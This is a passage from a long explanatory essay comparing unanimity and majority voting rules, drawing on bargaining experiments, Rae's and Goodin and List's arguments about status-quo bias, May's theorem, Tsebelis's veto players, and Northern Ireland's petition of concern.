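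The game comes from a model of legislatures by David Baron and John Ferejohn, which predicts immediate agreement under either rule. If the first proposal fails, £18 of the original £20 remains, and each member can expect a third of that on average, or £6. A member should therefore accept an offer of about 30% or more of the original £20. Under majority rule, the proposer should offer 30% to one member, keep 70% and give the third member nothing. Under unanimity, the proposer should offer 30% to each of the others and keep 40%.

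87% of first-round proposals passed under majority rule and 70% under unanimity. The difference was statistically significant (p = 0.04), but the test treated votes as independent, which probably makes the result look more certain than it is.

Unanimity would cause more proposals to fail than majority rule even if people voted the same way under both, because a proposer needs two other votes instead of one. Miller and Vanberg tested whether people also become more likely to reject a given offer under unanimity. When offers were above 31%, students accepted about 90% of them under either rule. At the break-even level, however, they rejected 64% of offers under unanimity, compared with 48% under majority rule.

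Refusing a proposal is safer under unanimity. If the proposal fails and everyone then follows the theory, members can expect the following amounts from the remaining £18.

| Position in the next round | Majority | Unanimity |
|---|---|---|
| Proposer | £12.60 | £7.20 |
| Second member | £5.40 | £5.40 |
| Third member | £0 | £5.40 |
| Average | £6 | £6 |

The averages are equal, but under majority rule the students had good reason to fear that refusing an offer might leave them with nothing. About half of the first proposals under majority rule were equal splits, but over the last ten periods more than three quarters gave one member nothing. Under unanimity, almost all proposals gave everybody at least 30%.

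Holding out brought the students very little. In 22 cases under unanimity, a student voted against the proposal that the computer then picked. On average, these students refused 28% of £20 (£5.60) and were next offered 32% of £18 (£5.76), while their group lost £2.

At £2 each, the extra failures also cost a group only about 34p on average, or 11p per student. A cautious student who didn't know what position they would be in might gladly pay that to avoid the risk of getting nothing. Nobody could end the game worse off than they started, so it measures decision costs but not the harm that a veto can prevent.

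Miller and Vanberg describe an experiment by John Kagel and colleagues (2010) in which only one member of each three-person group could block a decision. That member got a larger share, and groups took longer to agree than they did without a veto.

### Larger groups and conversation

Miller and Vanberg (2014), in *Group size and decision rules in legislative bargaining*, ran a similar experiment with 101 students in groups of three or seven. This time the money halved after each failed proposal. The table shows how many first-round proposals passed.

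| Rule | Three members | Seven members |
|---|---|---|
| Majority | 88% | 75% |
| Unanimity | 74% | 67% |

Buchanan and Tullock had expected unanimity's disadvantage to grow with group size. Instead, the gap between the rules narrowed from 14 percentage points to 8, though this could be due to chance. Making failure five times as expensive hardly changed the results for groups of three. This suggests that many students rejected offers they thought unfair without calculating exactly what refusing would cost them.

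The follow-up gave only limited support to the idea that a veto makes people bargain harder. In groups of three, students refused 43% of offers below a third of the money under unanimity and 46% under majority rule. They looked tougher under unanimity only when offers were compared with an equal split among the members whose votes were needed. Under majority rule that share is half the money, and students refused only 26% of offers below it. In groups of seven, students accepted 75% of offers below a seventh of the money under unanimity but only 51% under majority rule.

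Much of the delay came from the number of people who had to agree. In groups of seven under unanimity, each person accepted 91% of other people's proposals. If the six people responding to a proposal had decided independently, all six would have accepted 57% of the time. They actually did so 67% of the time, presumably because several people tended to refuse the same stingy proposals. Proposers in larger groups also asked for more under unanimity, taking 1.28 times an equal share on average, compared with 1.07 times in groups of three.

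The students in these experiments couldn't talk to each other. Agranov and Tergiman's *Communication in bargaining games with unanimity* (2018) found that conversation eliminated the inefficiency that unanimity otherwise caused and led groups to divide the money equally. Their *Communication in multilateral bargaining* found that under majority rule, conversation instead let proposers keep more, partly because the other members competed for a place in the winning coalition. Miller's *Group Size, Decision Rules, and Communication in Legislative Bargaining* found that free conversation reduced delay under both rules.

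These results are encouraging for unanimity, but discussion in a laboratory takes very little time or effort. A committee that avoids failed votes by negotiating for six months has still used a lot of its members' time and effort to reach a decision.

### When waiting pays

Delay is wasteful if the money shrinks but can be useful if the money may grow. For example, a committee dividing next year's budget might do better to wait until it knows how much revenue will come in.

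Suppose three people can divide £15 now or wait for a final meeting at which they expect to have £18. Each expects £6 on average from waiting. Under majority rule, today's proposer can offer one person slightly more than £6, keep almost £9 and leave the third person with nothing. Two people gain from settling early, although the group gives up £3. Under unanimity, all three would need at least £6, or £18 in total, so no division of £15 is acceptable to everyone and the group waits.

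In *Bargaining in the Shadow of Uncertainty*, Agranov, Eraslan and Tergiman (2024) tested the theoretical prediction that premature deals can occur under majority rule but never under unanimity, and their experiment supported it. The paper's 2020 version reports that unanimity was at least as efficient as majority rule however the amount of money varied, and that its advantage was largest when waiting was most valuable. Groups under unanimity seldom waited without good reason. Majority groups shared more equally than the theory predicted, which made members less afraid of being excluded from a later deal and so gave them less reason to settle early.

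### Reaching Pareto-optimal results

In a model where a group chooses a point on a line, Dougherty and Edward (2005) found that majority rule almost always does better than unanimity at selecting Pareto-optimal points if proposals are random, and at least as well if people propose their own favourite points. Their paper, *A Nonequilibrium Analysis of Unanimity Rule, Majority Rule, and Pareto*, challenges the expectation that unanimity would do better because it passes only changes that everybody accepts.

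Suppose three people want budgets of 40, 50 and 60, and each prefers a budget closer to their own figure. The current budget is 30. Any budget from 40 to 60 is Pareto-optimal. The first person will accept a budget between 30 and 50, the second between 30 and 70, and the third between 30 and 90. Budgets between 30 and 50 can therefore pass under unanimity, while those between 30 and 70 can pass under majority rule.

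A budget proposed at random between 0 and 100 has a 10% chance of being Pareto-optimal and passing under unanimity, compared with 20% under majority rule. Under unanimity, a small improvement can make further progress harder. If the group first moves to 35, the first person will refuse anything above 45, so the chance falls to 5%. Under majority rule, it stays at 20%.

Majority rule reaches Pareto-optimal results faster partly because it can make some people worse off. A budget of 55 is Pareto-optimal, but the first person likes it less than the original 30, just as Town 3 preferred no project to B. If we count only Pareto-optimal results that leave nobody worse off than at the start, unanimity has the advantage, because it can never raise the budget above 50.

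Dougherty and Edward later argued that majority rule can also match or beat unanimity when people make strategic proposals. Dougherty, Pitts and colleagues (2014) tested this argument in *An experimental study of the efficiency of unanimity rule and majority rule*, in which groups chose a point on a plane. Groups using majority rule reached the Pareto-optimal region sooner than groups using unanimity, left it at the same rate and were more likely to finish there.

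These games have a limited number of rounds, so speed matters. With unlimited time, a group using unanimity could keep looking for improvements until none remained. A rational proposer in the last round could also reach a Pareto-optimal point by choosing their own favourite among the points that everyone would accept. If that point were not Pareto-optimal, the proposer could find another that was better for everyone, including themselves. But Dougherty and colleagues' 2009 version reports that proposers in the final round did not behave rationally, and that giving people complete information did not change the main result.

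Theorists still disagree about how efficient majority rule is. Luppi and Parisi (2026), in *The Efficiency Paradox of Majoritarian Democracy*, argue that when policies have several dimensions, a majority generally chooses a result that is not Pareto-optimal, even if its members can pay one another. In their model, the minority loses more than the majority gains. They recommend remedies such as supermajority rules.

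### Paying for a common project

Glassmann and Sauermann (2012), in *Decision Costs and Welfare Effects of Democratic Voting Rules*, studied a situation in which groups are tempted to let others pay. They put 288 people in Cologne into groups of three, and combined four groups into each community. In every round, a group received 20 points and chose how many to contribute to a project that benefited the whole community. If a group contributed n points and all four groups together contributed N, each of its members earned

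20 − n + 0.5N

If all four groups contributed everything, each member earned 40 points, twice as much as if nobody contributed. But if one group kept its points while the other three contributed everything, each member of that group earned 50. Under majority rule, two of a group's three members had to name the same contribution, and under unanimity all three had to. Each group voted until enough members agreed.

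Over the first 12 of 15 rounds, majority groups contributed an average of 14.33 points and unanimity groups 11.48. Average earnings equal 20 plus the average contribution, so people under majority rule earned about 9% more. The evidence for this difference is fairly weak (p = 0.089). The difference in effort is much clearer, as majority groups needed 1.73 ballots per decision and unanimity groups needed 5.69.

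Glassmann and Sauermann attribute the lower contributions under unanimity to the greater influence it gave the most selfish member. Under majority rule, the member who wanted a middling contribution usually prevailed. They conclude that vetoes can move a group away from a Pareto-optimal result.

That is a fair criticism of vetoes within each group, but Buchanan and Tullock wanted agreement from everyone a decision affects. In this experiment, each group's contribution affected twelve people, and only three of them had a vote. The experiment resembles four countries deciding separately how much to spend on reducing pollution. It doesn't show what would happen if all twelve had to approve a joint plan.

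### Letting groups choose the rule

Buchanan and Tullock expected people to choose different rules for different kinds of decision. Grüner, Engelmann and colleagues (2020), in *Minority Protection in Voting Mechanisms*, asked 130 people to choose rules for groups of five before they knew their own gains or losses. If winners gain G on average and losers lose L, the number of votes that gives the highest expected total is

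n × L ÷ (L + G), rounded up

where n is the size of the group. If winners gain €2 and losers lose €5, the formula gives 3.6, so a proposal should need four votes. If winners gain only €1, it gives 4.2, and unanimity is best.

People generally chose stricter rules when losses were larger, but picked the best rule only 34% of the time. When unanimity was best, they chose it 48% of the time. If everyone then voted in their own interest, the rules they chose would produce 63% of the achievable gains, compared with 59% if every group always used simple majority. Most of the loss came from the 16% of choices that protected the wrong side, for example by making a change hard to pass when its supporters had more at stake than its opponents.

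People also chose stricter rules when losses became more likely. The formula leaves out this probability because the vote will show how many people expect to lose. The formula is a form of aggregation, like the thresholds in Rae's model, even when its result is unanimity.

People may be more public-spirited about rules than about individual decisions. In Engelmann and Grüner's *Tailored Bayesian Mechanisms* (2013), participants chose a voting rule after learning what they stood to gain or lose from a proposal. A selfish person who stood to gain would choose to let a single yes vote pass it, and one who stood to lose would require unanimity. But many people with little at stake chose rules closer to the one best for the group. When they voted on the proposal itself, they mostly followed their own interests. This gives some support to Buchanan and Tullock's hope that people can agree on rules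 more easily than on decisions, at least when their stakes are small.

In *An experimental investigation of the calculus of consent*, Hoffer and Niederjohn (2025) tested how people respond to the two costs in Buchanan and Tullock's theory. Seventeen groups of five chose how many votes it would take to select a point on a grid. Members lost money if the point was far from their own favourite, and the group paid a fee for each vote the proposer collected. On average, members wanted to require 2.2 votes when the fee was high and losses from distance were small, and 3.7 when the fee was low and those losses were large.

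No group chose unanimity in any of the 153 rounds, and groups with rules that were easier to satisfy generally earned more. But the experimenters set the price of each vote, so part of that advantage was built into the game. The study shows that people respond sensibly to decision costs, but not how high those costs are in real life. Hoffer and Niederjohn also describe an experiment by James Walker and colleagues (2000) that favoured unanimity. When groups chose their own rule and their members had symmetric preferences, groups that chose unanimity came closer to the highest possible total than groups that chose majority rule.

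A group can also keep the veto without requiring everyone to vote yes. Bouton and colleagues, in *Get rid of unanimity* (2014), favour majority rule combined with a veto. A member can vote no without blocking the proposal, or use the veto to stop it. Suppose a proposal would benefit all three members of a committee, and each has an 80% chance of recognising this. If they vote honestly, all three will vote yes only 51% of the time, but at least two will do so 90% of the time. Under the combined rule, the proposal would usually pass, and a member who was sure of being harmed could still stop it. But a harmful proposal could pass if two members misjudged it and the third voted no without using the veto. A member holding out for a better offer could also use the veto as they would a no vote under unanimity.

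### From students to institutions

Laboratory experiments can isolate the effect of a voting rule because two sets of similar people can play the same game with only the rule changed. Glassmann and Sauermann point out that researchers who study real institutions, such as the European Union's Council of Ministers, have to separate the rule from everything else that affects cooperation. The experiments make it fairly safe to conclude that unanimity causes more failed votes when people can't talk and delay costs money.

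The size of the effect is much less likely to carry over. The Oxford students earned about £10 each for an hour's work and could divide the money however they liked. A government may be deciding whether to close a hospital, which it can't divide in the same way. Glassmann and Sauermann warn against applying their results to real institutions without considering conditions such as trust, unequal power and how long people expect to work together. The experiments show how much conditions matter, since conversation can remove the delays and a growing surplus can make waiting worthwhile.

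In many of these games, failing to agree is also equally costly for everyone. When the £20 shrinks to £18, all three students have less to divide, so they all have a reason to settle. In a parliament or a treaty organisation, some members may prefer the status quo to any deal they are likely to get. They lose nothing by refusing, so they can hold out much longer than the students can.

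## Does unanimity protect individuals or the status quo?

The main objection to unanimity is that anyone who prefers the status quo can impose it on everybody else by refusing to agree. Town 3 could veto a project that would harm it, but the owner of a polluting factory could also veto a law against pollution.

### How one refusal decides for everyone

The philosopher Brian Barry, who criticised unanimity in 1965, later used the example of five passengers deciding whether to allow smoking in their railway compartment. Suppose one wants to smoke and four want clean air. If passengers may smoke until all five agree to a ban, the smoker gets their way. If nobody may smoke until all five agree to allow it, the other four get clean air. The passengers' wishes and the voting rule are the same in both cases, and only the default differs.

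*Special Majorities Rationalized* (Goodin and List, 2003) quotes Barry's complaint that supporters of the status quo couldn't get the required majority for it either. In the compartment example, smoking continues although four out of five people oppose it. Barry concluded that people should abide by a simple majority when there is no reason to favour one option in advance.

Philosophers at Birkbeck College faced this problem when someone asked for a smoking ban in their common room. According to Times Higher Education, they spent two years discussing how to decide, then voted 25 to 23 against the ban. Smoking presumably continued during those two years.

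The starting point matters just as much for the three towns. Town 3 can use its veto to stop B from being built, but if Towns 1 and 2 built B before Town 3 got its veto, Town 3 can't get rid of it, because the other two prefer B to every alternative. Payments don't help, because Town 3 would have to offer them at least 18 units to give up B and would recover only one.

### Rae's argument that not everyone can have a right of consent

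Rae took this objection further in 1975. At any moment, the law requires, forbids or permits a given act. If people disagree about which it should do, at least one of them will live under a rule they reject. Putting off the decision doesn't avoid this, because the existing rule continues or, if there isn't one, the act is permitted.

If a group tried to give every member a veto over both changing a policy and keeping it, the members might find, in Rae's words, that they had "both refused to change policy and refused to keep it the same". The policy must either change or stay the same, so somebody's refusal would have no effect.

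Goodin and List quote Rae's examples. He challenged readers to find a way of postponing a decision on the legality of abortion that they could explain to a pregnant woman. If abortion is illegal and the debate lasts a year, the delay has the same effect on her as a decision to keep it illegal. When an election produces no winner, either somebody governs provisionally or nobody governs. When countries fail to agree on a treaty, they still have the problem it was meant to solve.

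Inaction can also mean continuing a war. Rae cites Alexander Hamilton's warning that if peace needs more than a majority, an ally who wants the war to go on can much more easily use bribery to prevent peace. The ally has to win over only enough people to block it.

In Rae's harshest example, requiring everyone's consent for every change lets him keep his twenty-seventh fur coat even though giving it up would feed somebody else's sick child. Tullock's *Comment on Rae's "The Limits of Consensual Decision"* (1975) cites work by the economists Harold Hochman and James Rodgers on redistribution that also benefits the givers. Suppose feeding the child costs 20, and each of ten rich people would pay up to 3 to see the child fed. None would pay the whole 20, but all ten would accept a tax of 2 each. Unanimity therefore allows some help for the poor, but only if all ten care enough to accept the tax.

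Owners keep their coats partly because the law stops other people from taking them. This weakens a reply that a defender of consent might make, that the coat's owner imposes nothing on the child, whereas a tax collector would impose something on the owner. Buchanan and Tullock didn't rely on this distinction. In a passage reproduced in *Quotation of the Day* (DBx, 2017), they wrote that factory smoke that dirties a neighbour's laundry is no more an external cost than a tax the neighbour pays unwillingly. If both count as external costs, a veto over government action protects people only from the tax.

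Rae's argument leaves open whether people should have a veto over some changes, which depends on how good the default is.

### What happens when a law expires

Suppose nine of ten fishing villages want a limit on catches and the tenth doesn't. If there is no limit and adopting one needs unanimous approval, the tenth can block it. If a permanent limit exists and repeal needs unanimous approval, any of the nine can keep it. But if the limit expires every year unless all ten villages renew it, the tenth can end it by refusing. A unanimity rule therefore favours the limit's supporters in one case and its opponent in the other two.

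As Rae reads Wicksell's proposal on taxation, a parliament would need unanimity both to increase spending and to continue it. Rae mentions an Indiana congressman named Landgrebe, who claimed to have voted against every non-military appropriation in the Congress of 1971–73. Under a strict version of Wicksell's rule, Landgrebe alone could have ended all of that spending.

Rae thinks Calhoun also wanted a veto over existing policies. Calhoun had defended South Carolina's attempt to nullify federal tariffs, and by the 1840s the South was losing influence over federal policy. A veto over new laws would have protected the South only from further losses. But a veto over existing laws only changes the default from the current law to no law, which suits people who do well without one.

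### The case for majority rule

In 1952 the mathematician Kenneth May proved that simple majority is the only rule for choosing between two options that meets four conditions. The rule must give a result, which may be a tie, for every combination of votes. It must treat voters alike, so that only the number of votes on each side matters (anonymity). It must treat the options alike, so that if everybody switches sides, the result switches too (neutrality). If an option is tied or ahead and someone switches to it, that option must win (positive responsiveness).

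An example with three voters shows why. Suppose x gets two votes and y gets one, but x doesn't win. By neutrality, y wouldn't win if it had two votes and x had one, so that vote would end in a tie or a win for x. If one of y's supporters then switched to x, x would have to win by positive responsiveness. But x would then have two votes to y's one, and we assumed x doesn't win with that count. The assumption is therefore false, and x must win.

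Supermajority rules violate neutrality. In *Contractarianism, constitutionalism, and the status quo*, Munger and Vanberg (2021) give the example of five voters under a two-thirds rule. If three want a change and two don't, the status quo survives. If all five switch sides, it survives again, though neutrality requires the result to reverse.

Law & Liberty's *More on Supermajority Rules* points out that supermajority rules still satisfy anonymity, meaning that the result doesn't depend on who casts which vote. A defender can therefore say that these rules treat people equally, even though they favour the status quo over other options. But the political scientist Anthony McGann, whom Munger and Vanberg quote, replies that some people like the status quo more than others do, so favouring it also favours them.

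Rae's committee of five, where each member is equally likely to vote for or against a change, shows the size of this advantage. Under unanimity, a member who opposes the change always gets their way, while one who supports it does so only 6% of the time. Under majority rule, both get their way 69% of the time.

Waldron describes the principle behind this argument in *A Majority in the Lifeboat*. It holds that when people disagree about a decision that somebody must make on behalf of them all, the fairest method is to count votes and choose the option with the most support. Ronald Dworkin saw no point in this principle, because having more supporters doesn't make an option right.

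Equality alone doesn't lead to majority rule, however. Saunders notes in *Democracy, Political Equality, and Majority Rule* that a group could also treat its members equally by drawing one person's vote at random and following it. In the committee of five, each member would then get their way 60% of the time, which is less than under majority rule. But a member whom the other four always outvote would win one decision in five instead of none.

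McGann argues that majority rule also protects minorities better than unanimity, because a losing group can form a new coalition. Suppose the three towns share 12 units of revenue each year, and Towns 1 and 2 have been taking 6 each. Under unanimity, Town 3 gets nothing as long as either of them refuses to change the division. Under majority rule, Town 3 can propose a division that benefits both itself and Town 1, with 8 units for Town 1, none for Town 2 and 4 for itself. Town 2 can then try to win one of them over with another offer. McGann thinks the fear of such offers encourages majorities to include other groups from the start.

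If the towns begin with 4 units each, unanimity looks much better, because Town 3 can always veto losing its share, whereas under majority rule the other two could take all of it next year. But McGann's argument is about people who choose a voting rule long before they know what the status quo will be. Even an unchanged law can have new effects, as when computers made old privacy laws matter much more. A cautious person might therefore care most about escaping a bad status quo, which is easiest under majority rule.

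This argument depends on coalitions changing. If Towns 1 and 2 share a religion and refuse to deal with Town 3, Town 3 gains nothing by making them offers. Goodin and List accept that such a minority may need a veto. But a veto can also protect people who are already powerful. *When Should the Majority Rule?* distinguishes limits on majorities that protect individual rights, such as the US Bill of Rights, from rules like the Senate filibuster. It describes the filibuster as protecting the interests of legislative minorities, though arguably not their rights.

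### Buchanan's defence and the question of who pays

Buchanan insisted that reform has to start from where people are, but he didn't think this made existing arrangements just. In a 1975 exchange with the economist Warren Samuels, he said he was unwilling to discuss any change except by agreement. He asked what entitled either of them to "impose our private values as criteria for social change".

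Munger and Vanberg argue that critics of the status quo therefore need a standard for judging it, and that Buchanan doubted whether any standard existed apart from agreement. This is a serious challenge, but it also applies to defenders of the status quo, because someone who has no standard for calling it unjust also has none for calling it legitimate. Munger and Vanberg mention a milder reading of Buchanan, in which unanimous agreement is enough to make a change legitimate but isn't always necessary, so majorities may sometimes change an unjust status quo without everyone's consent.

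Buchanan thought people could remove bad arrangements by compensating those who benefit from them. Suppose a landowner's grandfather seized a road by force, and the landowner now charges each of ten farmers a toll of 5. The toll also discourages trade that would be worth a total of 20 to the farmers. Abolishing the toll would gain the farmers 70 and cost the landowner 50, so everybody would be better off if the farmers paid the landowner any amount between 50 and 70 to abolish it.

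Critics answer that the farmers would be buying back what the landowner's family took from them. Ending the injustice is worth 70 to the farmers, but if the landowner holds out for 69, they will gain only 1. And if the toll didn't discourage any trade, the farmers would gain exactly what the landowner lost, so no payment could make both sides better off. Compensation can therefore remove an unjust holding by consent only if the holding is also wasteful, or if its owner will give it up for less than it is worth.

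People may also agree because the alternative is worse. Munger and Vanberg quote the political scientist Barry Weingast, who observes that groups often accept provisions biased against them because failure to agree would ruin the chance of establishing democracy.

Buchanan's followers don't always favour a veto over changes in the rules. Viktor Vanberg, writing in Liberty Matters (2013), argues that the founders of a firm or sports club have good reason to let fewer than all the members change its constitution, since circumstances will change. People accept that provision when they join. Most citizens never made such a choice, and leaving a country is much harder than leaving a club. Munger and Vanberg add that easy exit makes every voting rule less dangerous, including majority rule, so it isn't a reason to prefer unanimity.

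Another defence of unanimity is that it keeps rules stable. Buchanan and the economist Geoffrey Brennan argued that rules help people predict what others will do, and that constant change destroys this information. A family that bought a house under one set of planning laws may suffer if the council rewrites them every year. This is a good reason to give notice of changes, phase them in and perhaps require more than a bare majority. It is a weaker reason for a permanent veto, because a veto would also preserve rules that nobody relies on.

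### When inaction deserves an advantage

Some decisions call for a bias toward one outcome. Goodin and List accept the presumption of innocence in criminal trials, where the reason for making conviction harder than acquittal doesn't depend on which outcome is the status quo.

They use a model of juries that goes back to the eighteenth-century mathematician Condorcet. If guilt and innocence are equally likely at the start, and each juror independently reaches the right answer with probability p, a lead of d votes for guilt makes the defendant guilty with probability

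p^d / (p^d + (1 − p)^d)

Suppose p is 70%. A vote of seven to five then gives an 84% probability of guilt, and a vote of eight to four gives 97%. If conviction requires 95% certainty, seven votes are too few but eight are enough. Real jurors hear the same evidence and discuss it, so their votes aren't independent, and a cautious legal system might require a larger lead.

Irreversible harm provides a similar reason for caution. Suppose a town thinks a dam has an 80% chance of bringing a gain of 10 and a 20% chance of destroying a valley, a loss of 30. Building it now has an expected value of 8 − 6 = 2. If a year's study costing 2 would show which outcome to expect, waiting has an expected value of 8 − 2 = 6, because the town would build only if the result was favourable. But suppose the town could remove a bad dam after a year and restore the valley, losing only 3. Building immediately would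 then have an expected value of 8 − 0.6 = 7.4, which is more than waiting would bring.

This supports a bias towards whichever option people can still reverse, which isn't always inaction. If a fish stock will collapse unless the villages limit their catches this year, a temporary limit is the cautious choice. The pregnant woman in Rae's example can't recover the time a legislature spends on further study. A unanimity rule, however, protects the default whether or not the default's effects can be undone.

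### Ways to reduce the bias

Expiry dates can make people more willing to try a change whose costs are uncertain. Suppose Towns 1 and 2 offer Town 3 two units a year to accept B, and Town 3 thinks B will probably cost it one unit a year but might cost it twenty. Town 3 may refuse a permanent agreement but accept one that lapses after a year unless all three towns renew it, because it could then lose at most 18 units. However, Town 3 could demand a larger payment at each renewal, and the other towns would hesitate to build anything meant to last forty years. If a majority could renew the agreement, the other towns could plan ahead, but Town 3 would lose its protection after the first year.

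The method of counting votes can also add to the bias. Vermeule (2005), in *Absolute Voting Rules*, describes a body of 100 members in which 40 vote for a proposal, 20 vote against it and 40 are absent or abstain. The proposal has two thirds of the votes cast, but it fails if the rules require a majority of all members. Being absent or abstaining then has the same effect as voting for the status quo, so members can help defeat a proposal without openly opposing it. Counting only the votes cast removes this effect, provided the rules also require a minimum number of members to be present.

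Goodin and List propose a symmetrical supermajority rule, which requires the same large majority for every option, including the status quo. A committee of nine might need six votes to adopt a policy and six to reject it, so a vote of five to four would decide nothing. They prove that no rule can simultaneously give minorities a veto, treat both options alike and always produce a winner when one side has more votes. Simple majority doesn't give minorities a veto, ordinary supermajorities don't treat the options alike, and symmetrical supermajorities don't always produce a winner.

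Something still has to happen when neither side gets enough votes. Goodin and List give the example of a drug with mild effects. The state licenses the drug if it is 90% certain to work, bans it if it is 90% certain to do more harm than good, and otherwise lets shops sell it without official approval. This default is a sensible compromise for a mild drug, but it favours people who want to buy the drug over those who want a ban.

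Their more general remedy is to hand undecided questions to someone else. When an appeal court splits evenly, the lower court's judgment stands, whichever side it favoured. A federation could similarly let each member state decide whenever the federal level can't reach a supermajority. This works well when the states already have different laws, because there is no single status quo for the federation to protect. It would also work for smoking in railway compartments, if each compartment could set its own rule. It works badly for river pollution, because a town upstream can impose its choice on everyone downstream.

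Goodin and List also suggest that courts could fill some gaps by working out what a legislature's earlier decisions imply. Suppose more than two thirds of the members accept an aim, and more than two thirds accept that a tax is necessary to achieve it. More than one third must accept both, and if they are consistent, they also accept the tax. Fewer than two thirds can therefore oppose it, so a court that upheld the tax would not be overruling a supermajority. Longer chains of reasoning need larger majorities at every step.

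The fallback could also be a lottery, in which one town's vote is drawn at random if the three towns can't agree. Towns 1 and 2 would choose B and Town 3 would choose C, so B has a two-thirds chance of being chosen. The towns' expected gains are 7, 5.7 and 1.3, a total of 14. B is worth a total of 17, so all three can do better by agreeing to B with payments that leave them with 8, 6.7 and 2.3. Any town can still refuse, but refusal now leads to the lottery instead of to Q.

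But if Town 3 would lose a hundred units under B, the same lottery would give it a two-thirds chance of disaster, which its veto was meant to prevent. A group could use lotteries when the stakes are small and keep vetoes for grave losses. Somebody would then have to judge which losses are grave, and Town 3 would have a reason to exaggerate its own.

Critics and defenders of unanimity still disagree about which side must justify its view of the status quo. Goodin and List argue that anyone who wants to treat one option differently from the others must justify doing so. Munger and Vanberg want those who reject the status quo's special position to supply a standard for judging it. For the farmers and the landowner, the answer determines whether the landowner must show a right to the toll or the farmers must pay to end it.

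## What do vetoes do in political institutions?

A new law usually needs the agreement of several parties, chambers or governments. In *Decision Making in Political Systems*, George Tsebelis (1995) proposed comparing countries by their veto players, the people or bodies who must agree before a policy can change. Greece can change a law by a vote of its parliament, while the United States needs the agreement of the House, the Senate and the president, unless two thirds of both chambers vote to override the president.

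Tsebelis's theory predicts how far policy can move but does not address whether it should. In *Veto Players and Institutional Analysis*, Tsebelis (2000) observed that people who like the status quo will like whatever makes it hard to change.

### Three parties and a working week

Suppose three parties are setting the maximum working week. The Left wants 36 hours, the Centre 38 and the Right 44, and each prefers a limit closer to its own figure. If the current limit is s, a party that wants p will accept any limit between s and 2p − s, the point equally far from p on the other side. Tsebelis calls the set of policies that every veto player prefers to the status quo the status quo's "winset".

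| Parties with a veto | Limits that can replace 48 hours | Limits that can replace 40 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Left | 24 to 48 | 32 to 40 |
| Left and Centre | 28 to 48 | 36 to 40 |
| Left and Right | 40 to 48 | none |
| All three | 40 to 48 | none |

Giving the Right a veto alongside the Left and Centre cuts the first range from 20 hours to 8. If the Right wanted 47 hours instead of 44, only limits between 46 and 48 could pass. When the current limit is 40, the Left wants to shorten the week and the Right wants to lengthen it, so no change can pass.

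Giving the Centre a veto alongside the Left and Right blocks no further changes, because the Centre stands between them and likes any change that they both like. Tsebelis calls such a player "absorbed". Counting vetoes can therefore mislead, since even ten more parties with vetoes between the Left and the Right would block no further changes.

The result also depends on who makes the proposal. Suppose all three parties have a veto, the limit is 48 hours and one party can make a take-it-or-leave-it offer. The Left would propose just over 40, which the Right barely prefers to 48. The Right would propose 44, and the others would accept. For this reason, Tsebelis argues that the US Congress has more influence over legislation than the president, who can only accept or refuse the bill Congress has written.

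A stable coalition can create vetoes without any change in the voting rule. Suppose five equal parties want limits of 34, 36, 40, 44 and 46 hours, and the current limit is 42. If any three parties can combine, the three that want the lowest limits can pass anything between 38 and 42. But if the parties that want 36, 40 and 44 have formed a government and act only together, the party that wants 36 will refuse any increase and the party that wants 44 will refuse any cut, so the limit stays at 42.

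Politicians can sometimes get around a veto by using a different procedure. When President François Mitterrand refused to sign decrees from a right-wing French government, its majority in parliament introduced the same measures as ordinary bills, which he couldn't veto. Judges can also change policy. Tsebelis notes that the US Supreme Court ordered school desegregation, and he argues that American courts can make such changes because the House, Senate and president seldom agree to overrule them.

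### Do more vetoes mean fewer laws?

Tsebelis tested the theory in *Veto Players and Law Production in Parliamentary Democracies* (1999), using laws on working time and working conditions in 15 West European countries from 1981 to 1991. Governments whose parties were further apart passed fewer of the 75 significant laws. But when he looked at each type of government separately, the relationship was statistically significant only for minimal winning coalitions, which would lose their majority if any party left.

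A much larger test reached a similar result. In *Veto player theory and reform making in Western Europe*, Angelova, Bäck and colleagues (2017) collected about 5,600 economic and social reforms from 13 countries over 20 years. Across all governments, distance between the parties had no clear effect on the number of reforms. In minimal winning coalitions, the predicted number fell from about 21 a year when the parties were closest together to 14 when they were furthest apart.

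This makes sense if some parties in government don't really have a veto. A coalition with votes to spare can pass a law over one partner's objection, and a minority government needs votes from parties outside it. The economy matters too, since governments passed about a quarter more reforms in years when it shrank. Other tests of the theory have had mixed results. Becher's *Constraining Ministerial Power* (2009) found that veto players limited what ministers could do about unemployment insurance and job protection in 20 countries. But Angelova and colleagues describe a study of labour treaties that found no support for the theory.

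Counting laws doesn't show whether the ones that weren't passed would have done any good. Tsebelis cites Daniel Treisman's finding, from 87 countries in the 1970s and 1980s, that federal states tended to keep their existing rate of inflation, which was usually low in rich countries and high in developing ones.

### Vetoes for groups

In *A Disquisition on Government*, published in 1851 after his death, Calhoun made the classic case for giving vetoes to groups. He argued that a majority of voters would use taxes and spending to enrich itself at the minority's expense. He proposed a "concurrent majority", under which the government could act only with the consent of each major interest. He expected the need for consent to encourage compromise, as it does among jurors who have to reach a unanimous verdict.

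Calhoun most wanted to protect the interest of Southern slaveholders. He was one himself, and in 1837 he called slavery "a positive good" in the Senate. Slaveholders were a national minority, but they were protecting their power over other people. His scheme gave no veto to enslaved people, who made up more than half of South Carolina's population in 1850. The South could already block a good deal through the Senate, where slave states had as many seats as free states until 1850. The House twice voted to ban slavery from any land taken from Mexico, but the Senate never agreed.

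The political scientist Arend Lijphart revived the idea for a different purpose in *Democracy in Plural Societies* (1977). He was writing about countries where religion, language or ethnicity divides voters so deeply that one group may lose every vote. He recommended that the groups in these countries govern together, share posts in proportion to their numbers and run some of their own affairs, and that each have a veto over matters vital to it.

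Lijphart recognised that a minority could abuse this mutual veto, but he gave three reasons to expect restraint. A group that blocks too much invites the others to do the same, and it will suffer from the deadlock too. Having a veto may also make a group feel secure enough not to use it. The first two reasons are weaker when one group prefers the status quo on most issues, because deadlock does it little harm.

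### Northern Ireland's petition of concern

Northern Ireland adopted group vetoes in the Good Friday Agreement of 1998. Unionists, who want to stay in the United Kingdom, had governed alone from 1921 to 1972, while nationalists, who want a united Ireland, were in permanent opposition. Members of the new Assembly had to register as unionist, nationalist or other.

Any 30 members could sign a "petition of concern" about a proposal. The proposal then needed the support of either a majority of the Assembly, including majorities of both unionists and nationalists, or 60% of the Assembly, including 40% of each group.

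The Northern Ireland Assembly recorded 33 petitions of concern between 2007 and 2011. The Detail's *Stormont's petition of concern used 115 times in five years* reports 115 in the following term. The rise in petitions overstates the increase in blocked measures, because the 115 petitions concerned only 31 bills and motions, and many targeted separate amendments to the same bill. The Democratic Unionist Party (DUP) filed 82 of the 115 by itself, and was the only party with enough seats to do so.

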